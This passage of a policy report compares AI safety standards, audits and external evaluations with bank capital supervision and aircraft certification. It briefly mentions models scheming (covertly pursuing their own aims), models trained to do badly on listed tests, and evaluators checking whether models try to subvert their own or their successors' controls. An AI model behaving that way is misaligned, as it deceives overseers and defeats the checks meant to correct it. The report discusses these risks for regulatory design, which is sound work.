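- *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which reached a second draft in January 2025, comes closest to a safety framework. It gives advice on predicting dangerous capabilities, preventing the theft of models, testing them and deciding whether to release them.
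- *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a January 2026 draft, deals with how to run tests and report the results. It comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models and was previously called the US AI Safety Institute.

Making the *AI Risk Management Framework* compulsory by law would achieve little, because the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The misuse guidance would be more useful, but it consists of recommendations, so a legislature would have to choose which ones to make mandatory.

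### How security levels for model weights could become a clause

Protection against the theft of model weights is probably the part of a safety framework closest to ready for a standard. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five security levels. Each level corresponds to the attackers it should stop, from amateurs at the first to the most capable states at the fifth. Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels in its framework. The third level and the EU Code's minimum security goal describe the attackers in almost the same way, as ten experienced professionals.

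A standards committee would have to translate that description of attackers into specific measures, because the Commission's checklist calls for tests that others can reproduce. If the committee instead told an assessor to hire ten professionals to attack the company, the result would depend on whom the assessor hired.

The Code already lists some of these, such as a register of the devices that store unreleased weights. A clause might require the developer to keep this register and to have an alarm that sounds whenever someone copies more than 1% of the weights to an unregistered device. To test the alarm, an assessor could make a dummy file of that size and try to copy it to such a device from twenty different staff accounts. The developer would pass only if all twenty attempts set off the alarm.

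A company's security engineers could propose this clause through their national standards body, perhaps because they already use such an alarm. A competitor with a cruder system might argue for 10%. Once the committee had agreed on a figure and the national bodies had approved the text, the Commission would check whether the standard provided the "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" that Article 55 requires and, if so, cite it. A developer without the alarm would then have to show that something else worked equally well.

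A company could pass the test even if a hostile state could still steal its weights. Some important safeguards would also be hard to write into a standard. Companies guard against spies among their own staff partly by vetting employees, but in its checklist the Commission prefers requirements about the product to ones about a company's competence or resources. That preference need not rule out a vetting requirement, since the Commission has cited EN 18286, which is almost entirely about how a company organises itself.

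### Two judgments on privately written law

If a private committee's choice between 1% and 10% has legal consequences, the public has reason to ask who made that choice and where they can read it. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with parts of this problem in two cases.

The first case arose after pyrite in crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt cracked the floors and ceilings of a youth centre in Dublin. Repairs cost about €1.55 million, and the builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the supplier. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. In October 2016 the Court ruled that it could, because the standard "forms part of EU law". A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, monitored its development and given it legal effect by publishing a reference to it. The Court also held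 that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract.

For AI, the judgment means the Court could interpret a clause like the one on copying weights, and the European Commission must properly supervise the people who write it. The Commission accepts a duty of "detailed monitoring", but says it can't interfere with the technical content as long as the drafters follow the procedure and the legal requirements. It can refuse to cite a standard that allows 10%, but it can't change the figure to 1% itself.

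In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their texts. In March 2024 the Court ruled for the non-profits, holding that because the standards were part of EU law, there was an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect standards.

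In 2023, the US federal appeals court in Washington similarly held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards online for non-commercial use once the government had incorporated them into law.

The Commission interprets the European ruling narrowly. In its view, the right of access begins when the Commission cites a standard, and drafts, minutes and experts' contributions remain confidential. DIN (2026) was charging at least €149.80 for the German draft of EN 18286, a price that might matter to a citizen who wanted to comment on ten drafts, though not to a company like OpenAI. At a March 2026 hearing of the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, a Commission official summarised the case law as requiring standards to be "public, free, and accessible". The Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation in October. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists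 uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the proposal.

The narrow reading is legally plausible, since a draft has no legal effect. But under it, people could read the final clause on weights without finding out who argued for the looser figure. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, asks the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed.

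### Are standards too slow for frontier AI?

In its first request, the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the two bodies aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

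The European Union's Digital Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules and cited late standards as one reason why complying with them had become harder than expected. A legislature that depends on a private committee for the details may therefore have to delay its own rules when the committee is late.

European standards take six years to develop on average, and the Commission's new proposal aims to cut this to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Even four years would be very slow for frontier AI, since no company had published a safety framework four years before December 2026.

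Defenders of the system can point to common specifications, which the Commission writes itself when a standard is late or inadequate. The new proposal would clarify when the Commission may use them and would let companies use interim documents to help show that they comply. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns that extending common specifications to more laws before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write them for high-risk AI, though it might reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

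It is better to standardise only what changes slowly. Companies will probably still need access controls, test records and a way to raise an alarm in 2030. A threshold for dangerous biological capability could be out of date within months, so it belongs in a document that officials can revise quickly.

### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission answered with a questionnaire from JTC 21, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence because the Commission has no official statistics and the committee's member list does not give professional affiliations. An "independent" expert could also be a consultant with corporate clients, so the complainants want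 consultants to name their clients.

Outsiders have some influence over standards. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small companies, leads the working group that developed EN 18286. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, contributed to the text from the beginning, and trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. But EU operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, and these grants have to cover their work on standards for everything from toys to machinery. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, still asks for stronger representation of small companies.

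The Commission also argues that companies have to be central because they have the expertise and will use the standards. But it has turned down a text the industry already uses. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and Anthropic has been certified under it since January 2025. The Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's, so Europe needed a separate standard, EN 18286.

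The objection would be stronger for a frontier standard, because so few companies build the largest models. A committee would know too little without them, but if they dominated it, the standard might only describe what they already do. Publishing members' affiliations and minutes would make it easier to notice if that happened, and would cost much less than creating a new source of expertise. Government evaluators such as CAISI could also provide technical knowledge that does not come from companies selling models.

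### What nobody can yet measure

The early ASME code shows what a standard can do when engineers agree on the measurements. It set the maximum working pressure of a boiler shell at

$$P = \frac{S \times t \times E}{R \times F}$$

where *S* is the strength of the steel, *t* its thickness, *E* the strength of the seam as a fraction of the solid plate's, *R* the inner radius and *F* a safety factor of 5. Half-inch steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a seam 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches gives about 147 pounds per square inch. Any inspector could repeat the calculation, and the boiler should burst only at about five times that pressure.

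There is no such formula for biological weapons, because nobody knows how a beginner's score on laboratory tasks relates to the probability of an attack. Two teams may also get different scores from the same model because one spent longer finding good prompts. If a committee fixed a passing score now, it would have little evidence for the number, and companies could train their models to stay just below it.

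This is a good argument against standard thresholds for now, but a weaker one against standards in general. A standard could specify how to run a test without setting a passing score, as CAISI's draft on benchmarks begins to do. For the biological test, it might require a minimum number of participants, a minimum effort to draw out the model's abilities, and a statement of the uncertainty in the result. The AI Office could then compare developers' results directly.

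## Regulators that rely on a company's own risk assessments

No standard yet specifies how to test for dangerous capabilities, so regulators have to rely on the tests that developers design. Under SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, a developer chooses a test, runs it, interprets the result and compares it with a threshold that it also chose. OpenAI based its defence of GPT-5.3-Codex largely on such tests.

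Bank supervisors and aviation regulators have relied on companies' own assessments for decades. The evidence from banking is better because researchers can compare thousands of predictions with what happened.

### How a bank's own model sets its capital

A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators set a minimum, which banks usually want to be low because capital is an expensive way to fund loans. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, agrees on international rules that its members put into their own law.

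Under the standard method, the rulebook gives each type of loan a risk weight. A €100 million loan with a weight of 100% needs €8 million of capital if the requirement is 8%. Since 2007, large banks have been able to use their own models instead. The bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a Basel formula turns this estimate into a risk weight. If the weight is 50%, the same loan needs only €4 million.

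Supervisors had a good reason to let banks use their own risk models. A flat risk weight requires the same capital for a loan to a solid company as for a loan to a shaky one, so it encourages banks to lend to the shaky one at a higher interest rate. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) adds that the model-based method encourages banks to build sound systems for measuring risk.

A bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own risk models, and *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how German banks obtained it. The bank first submitted a plan for moving its loan portfolios to the model-based method, usually within five years. For each portfolio, it had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. The supervisor examined the model and withheld approval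 if the data were too limited or the results unsatisfactory. After approval, every loan in the portfolio moved permanently, so the bank could not move only the loans that benefited most. The bank also had to check the model against actual defaults every year.

No AI law subjects a developer's capability tests to scrutiny this thorough. Even so, the supervisors' job was hard because many banks had more than 100 models, which together had thousands of parameters.

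### The 1996 back-test

Banks also trade shares, bonds and currencies, and here a supervisor can check a forecast the next day. The bank's model produces a "value at risk", the loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Under the rules that applied from the late 1990s, the capital requirement for trading was essentially

$$\text{capital} = k \times \sqrt{10} \times V$$

where *V* is the one-day value at risk, the square root of 10 scales it up to a ten-day period, and *k* is a multiplier that starts at 3.

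The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) made the multiplier depend on how accurate the bank's model had been. Every quarter, the bank counts its "exceptions", the days in the past 250 on which it lost more than the model forecast. An accurate model should have two or three exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
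| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

A bank that reports a one-day value at risk of $20 million needs about $190 million of capital for its trading. If it has seven exceptions in a year, the multiplier rises to 3.65 and the requirement rises to about $231 million. With ten exceptions, the requirement would be $253 million.

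The yellow zone exists because the number of exceptions is an unreliable sign of a model's accuracy. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions, while a model that covers only 98% of days has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. The Basel Committee therefore let banks in the yellow zone argue against the increase, but put the burden of proof on them. In the red zone the increase is meant to be automatic, and the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model.

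The higher multiplier does little to deter a bank from understating its risk. If the bank in the example understated its risk by a quarter and reported $15 million, it would need only $142 million in capital. Assuming that its trading results follow a normal distribution, it should then have about ten exceptions a year, which would put it in the red zone. Its requirement would rise to $190 million, the same amount it would have needed if it had reported honestly. The Committee chose the increases mainly to bring a poor model back up to the 99% standard, so they do little more than cancel the reduction in required capital, and they do so months later. Losing permission to use the model would be a stronger deterrent.

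### What banks did with this freedom

Behn and colleagues tested the loan models using the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample had adopted the model-based method, but they made about half of the loans. Because these banks moved their portfolios over gradually, each had some loans whose capital depended on its models and others still under the standard method. The banks reported default estimates for both groups of loans.

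For loans under the model-based method, the banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8%. The actual rate exceeded the prediction every year, ranging from 2.1% to 3.0%. For loans still under the standard method, the same banks' predictions were close to the actual rate in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The financial crisis alone therefore cannot explain why the predictions for the model-based loans were too low.

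The study also compared different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. These should be similar, because a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. But estimates that determined a bank's capital requirement were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have increased the capital required for the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

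These results do not show that anyone falsified a number. The study found no significant change in a bank's estimate for an existing borrower when the loan moved to the new method. The underestimates were larger for loans made after the rules changed, which suggests that the models became less reliable once capital requirements depended on them. The banks seem to have had some idea of the risk, since they charged average interest of 8.8% on the model-based loans and 7.9% on the others.

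*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines trading risk using 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, but its trading losses should still exceed that figure only one day in a hundred. If losses exceed it more often when the bank is short of capital, the bank may be understating its risk to reduce the capital it must hold.

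Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once. A bank's model could still have happened to fail just when its capital ran low, so they also compared banks just above and just below the line between the green and yellow zones. Those just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter. A bank's model is unlikely to get suddenly worse at that line, but a bank in the yellow zone already faces extra scrutiny and has less to lose from another exception.

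Sixteen banks is a small sample, and most of the exceptions came during the financial crisis. Still, the two studies used different data and different parts of the business, and both found the largest errors where banks had the most to gain. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little equity tend to choose less conservative modelling methods, a likely mechanism for these errors. Each choice may be defensible on its own, so a supervisor who reviews the models one at a time could easily miss the pattern.

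### A floor under the models

Supervisors tried to fix the models first. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed the models of the banks it supervises and made more than 5,000 findings. The review raised risk-weighted assets, the total of a bank's loans and other assets weighted by their risk, by about €275 billion. According to Arnal and Lannoo, large unexplained differences between banks remained afterward.

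The Basel Committee had meanwhile agreed on an "output floor" in 2017. A bank may still use its models, but its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give:

$$\text{risk-weighted assets} = \max(\text{model result},\ 0.725 \times \text{standard result})$$

In the Committee's example, a bank's approved methods give risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard method gives 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5, so the bank has to use 101.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs 8.12 in capital instead of 6.08. The standard method alone would have required 11.2, so the bank's models still reduce its requirement, but a more optimistic model would not reduce it further.

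The EU is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030, and European banks are lobbying to soften it. The European Commission said in July 2026 it would make proposals on the floor. US regulators instead proposed in March 2026 to drop most internal models for the largest banks, except in trading. Each trading desk's models would have to be sufficiently robust, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). The Federal Reserve is due to vote on the final rules on 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

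### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Under American aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety standards but can authorise a unit of a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf. The manufacturer proposes a plan for showing that the aircraft meets each requirement, and the FAA decides which checks to keep and which to delegate. Members of the unit then approve tests and analyses as if they were FAA officials, although the manufacturer pays them. The FAA issues the final certificate.

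Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process before two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The 737 MAX had a new flight-control function, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both accidents a false reading triggered it repeatedly.

By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Boeing made MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not know this. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had called the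 result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

Conflicting loyalties may be part of the reason. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. But even without delegation, the regulator might have accepted the four-second assumption, which was common in the industry.

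Congress kept the system but tightened it in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit and give them an adviser inside the agency. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and face penalties for interfering with the unit's work. The FAA may not delegate the key findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. In 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not eliminated them.

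### What carries over to AI

In both industries, the regulator decides how much risk is acceptable and the company measures the risk. The bank's forecast has to hold on 99% of days, and aviation rules cap the rate of catastrophic failures. AI developers measure the risk and also mostly decide how much is acceptable, so they have more freedom than the German banks had. They have a similar motive to underestimate risk, because a lower estimate can mean a quicker release and fewer safeguards.

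The back-test is much harder to transfer. A bank makes about 250 forecasts a year that its supervisor can check, but a catastrophe from AI should be extremely rare. Suppose a developer puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe from its models at 0.1%, when it is really 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is

$$0.999^{10} \approx 99\%$$

if the developer is right, and

$$0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$$

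if it is wrong by a factor of ten. Ten quiet years would therefore tell a regulator almost nothing about which figure was correct.

Regulators could still back-test the smaller predictions behind a risk assessment. If a developer predicts that its weapons classifier will miss no more than 1% of dangerous requests, an official could send it 250 such requests and count the misses. By the same arithmetic as for the banks, the regulator should ask for an explanation after five misses, and ten would almost certainly mean that the prediction was wrong. The developer could also predict how a new model will score on a test before running it, or how long outside testers will need to get past a safeguard. A good result would not prove that the classifier was safe, because real attackers look for whatever the test requests left out, but a bad result would give the regulator useful evidence without waiting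 for a disaster.

Bank supervisors can also check banks' risk estimates without waiting for a disaster. In a 2013 study, the Basel Committee gave 32 banks the same hypothetical loans to assess. Differences in their estimates could move a bank's capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. The AI Office could similarly ask each developer to assess the same openly available model using its own tests and risk tiers. If one company placed the model in its lowest tier and another demanded strong safeguards for it, officials would know that the difference came from the companies' methods.

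A floor for AI would have to take a different form, because there is no standard formula for catastrophic risk to take 72.5% of. A legislature could instead list safeguards that every model above a certain size must have, such as basic screening for weapons requests and a minimum level of security for model weights. A developer could use its own assessment to justify its choices above that minimum but not to go below it. The EU Code's security goal already works somewhat like this. Such a floor would burden some harmless models, just as the output floor raises the capital requirements of some banks whose loans are safe. That burden seems reasonable as long as the list is short and the safeguards are inexpensive.

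AI regulators could adopt aviation's rule about assumptions. A developer's estimate of biological risk may depend on assumptions about how many beginners would try to misuse the model and how quickly staff would notice them, much as Boeing's risk estimate depended on how fast it assumed pilots would react. An agency as small as the AI Office cannot repeat every test, but it could check the two or three assumptions that would change the conclusion if wrong. Employees who run capability tests could also owe a legal duty to the regulator, as Boeing's authorised staff did. The 737 MAX case suggests that this duty would be weak unless the law also protected those employees from their managers.

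### A common list of warning capabilities

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing companies' differing thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler abilities a model would need before it could do something very dangerous. Standards bodies such as NIST or CEN and CENELEC would maintain the list, and companies would refer to it in their frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could start by finding a preliminary consensus among developers.

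For biological weapons, the list might include working out why a laboratory procedure failed, or adapting a published method to different equipment. Each ability is easier to test than "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from OpenAI's 2023 framework that is open to interpretation. If every company reported on the same abilities, officials could compare the results. They would also get an earlier warning, because a model should acquire some of these abilities before it can combine them.

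However, the list would have to keep up with the technology. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's 2023 framework did not cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, although testers later found signs of that ability in one of the company's models. A slow-moving formal standard would have the same problem, and every company would miss the same risk. It is also uncertain how well the components predict the danger. A model might pass every separate laboratory test and still fail at the whole task, or find a route to the weapon that avoids one of the listed steps.

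A common list would therefore work better as a minimum for reporting than as a replacement for companies' own thresholds. Each developer would test for everything on the list and anything else it had reason to worry about. An agency could revise the list every few months, while the slower standards bodies settled how to run the tests. Requiring the full list would also avoid some of the trouble with bank models, because developers could not choose only the tests that suited them. They could still train a model to do badly on the listed tests without making it much safer, so officials would need to keep some of the test questions secret.

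### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Pistillo wants developers to commit, in their frameworks, to writing safety cases at set points in a model's development and release. Each developer would then choose safeguards based on the argument and its own confidence in it, and change its framework in response to any weaknesses the safety case exposed.

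For a model with extensive knowledge of biology, the main claim might be that releasing it will not significantly help beginners make a weapon. If tests show that the model could help them, the developer has to argue that its safeguards prevent this. That argument depends on three claims: the classifiers catch nearly all dangerous requests, staff quickly close any gaps that attackers find, and nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the classifiers. Each claim needs its own evidence. A reviewer who doubts that the weights are secure can then see that the main claim fails if they are not, however good the classifiers are.

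A safety case explains why the developer's evidence is sufficient, which a list of test scores does not do. The format also suits a field without agreed thresholds, because the developer can use whatever evidence it has as long as it gives this explanation. The EU Code already requires model reports that are close to safety cases.

British experience shows how much the value of a company's risk assessment depends on the people who review it. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases, and an operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its case. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft also had a safety case, but one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had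 missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared and checked it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe and treated the work as paperwork to confirm this.

AI developers could easily make the same mistake, since a company usually already hopes to release a model when it starts writing the safety case. A partial remedy is for a separate team to write the strongest case against release and for the company to send both documents to the regulator. The regulator also needs the power to reject a poor safety case before release, a power the EU Code does not give the AI Office.

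## Outside auditors and evaluators with a legal role

An agency with a few dozen staff cannot check every developer's risk assessments, so some lawmakers have given part of the job to outsiders. Auditors review a company's records and interview its staff to check whether it followed the rules. Evaluators test the models and safeguards directly. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the EU Code of Practice already calls for outside evaluations. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their companies, though no law required it.

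### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets that definition, whichever is later. The final text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer chooses the auditor without needing any agency's approval.

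The audit covers the section of the Act that contains the framework duty. The auditor checks whether the developer published a framework on all ten topics, followed it, issued its transparency reports, and sent the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, though an auditor might still examine incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company responds to them. Two law firms' summaries, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, instead describe the audit as covering the whole Act.

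The developer must let the auditor see everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The developer can forbid the auditor to take notes or make copies, and can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

The auditor then has to state whether the developer "substantially complied", a term the Act does not define. Suppose again that engineers switch off the weapons classifiers for a week, although the framework commits the developer to running them at all times. One auditor might call this substantial compliance because the classifiers ran for 51 of 52 weeks, while another might disagree because anyone could have asked the model for help with a weapon during the week they were off. The auditor must also describe and explain any "material deviations", so the report should probably mention the lapse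 either way. A favourable report would not rule out a fine, since the penalty section covers any failure to comply with the framework, substantial or not.

The report must also assess the company's internal controls. In this example, the auditor would ask who could switch the classifiers off, whose approval they needed, and whether the executive in charge had the authority to refuse. This assessment may be more useful than the verdict, because a weak approval process will probably cause more trouble the following year.

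The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The Attorney General would therefore probably need a subpoena to read the redacted parts. The drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain unredacted copies sometimes, because they exempted those copies from freedom-of-information requests.

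A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time, but an auditor who signs a careless report faces no penalty under the Act. Developers may eventually be able to follow a federal law instead, but only if that law also requires independent audits.

### How California and New York lost their audit clauses

Illinois took much of its audit clause from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The two texts have nearly the same wording about internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. SB 1047 would also have penalised auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important, which the Illinois law does not do.

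In the summer of 2025, a version of California's SB 53 required yearly audits starting in 2030. Auditors would have had to report any part of a company's safety framework that was too unclear to check. Legislators removed the audit clause in September, shortly before they passed the bill. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required yearly audits, but the legislature passed the bill without them in June 2025. Technology companies and trade groups were pressing for lighter rules in both states, which probably contributed to the removal of the audits.

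Both laws still require a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer could apparently comply by writing that it consults outsiders when it sees a need.

California's deleted clause would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous. An auditor looking for unclear passages could have found the ambiguity before a release depended on it. The Illinois auditor may recommend improvements to the company's policies but does not have to look for ambiguity.

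Legislators' attitudes to audits changed quickly. Less than a year after California dropped its audit clause, the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

### Auditing standards in a field without any

The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of a set of rules on how to plan an audit, collect evidence and stay independent. Accountants can apply them because companies must follow separate accounting rules, which define such things as when a sale counts as revenue. Frontier AI has no equivalent of those accounting rules, and the closest substitute is the framework that the developer wrote for itself.

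Accountants have standards for checking things other than accounts, which they use, for example, in SOC 2 reports on how a company protects its customers' data. Under these attestation standards, an accountant should take on a job only if the criteria are suitable, which includes being objective and reasonably measurable. A developer's promise to run classifiers on all public traffic would meet this requirement, but a promise to keep risk "acceptable" probably wouldn't unless the developer defined the word.

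Auditors could partly offset the incentive to write vague frameworks by refusing to give an opinion on undefined promises. If several did so, developers would have to define their promises or publish a report with obvious gaps. But a developer can look for an auditor who does not insist on definitions, and Illinois has not directed any agency to write the auditing standards or license the auditors. The first few audits may therefore set the pattern for later ones.

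Evaluators have started to write their own standards. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find, according to the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI models. Such conditions help readers judge how freely an evaluator worked, but they do not specify how much testing is enough.

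In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first level, auditors spend limited time on particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more internal information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, they would check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tried to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The highest levels need techniques that researchers have not yet fully developed.

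A legislature could use these levels to make its demands clearer. At present, one Illinois auditor could read policies for a week, another could spend three months testing whether staff followed them, and both could report substantial compliance. The Act requires auditors to describe their methods, so a careful reader could tell the difference. But a law that named a level would prevent the developer from simply buying the cheaper audit.

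Latham & Watkins expects the requirements to limit the pool of auditors significantly at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The firm suggests that companies with experience in SOC 2 or cybersecurity audits could build the expertise by 2028. A joint team of accountants and AI evaluators seems more realistic for the first year or two.

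### Outside evaluations under the EU Code

Signatories of the EU Code must have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions.

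The Code has two exceptions to the evaluation before release. One applies when the model is no more dangerous than a reference model that already counts as safe. The other applies when the developer has searched early enough for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

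The second exception is understandable, since few people can test whether a model helps with biological weapons and also have the necessary security. But the developer's terms also affect whether anyone applies. A call that offered two days of access, little pay and no right to publish might well attract nobody. The AI Office could reduce this problem by reading the terms of the call before it lets a developer rely on the exception.

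The Code's evaluators examine the model, while the Illinois auditor examines the company. In the weapons classifier example, a European evaluator might find that the classifiers miss 5% of dangerous requests but never learn that the company had switched them off for a week in March. An Illinois auditor might find the shutdown in the company's records but have no reason to test how well the classifiers work. A developer covered by both laws will need both checks, and neither authority automatically gets the other's results.

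### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders used to test models mostly after they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

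In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something like this. Companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can require certain redactions.

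OpenAI chose four organisations for its pilot, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its work as covering training, evaluations and internal use.
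- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar problems.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

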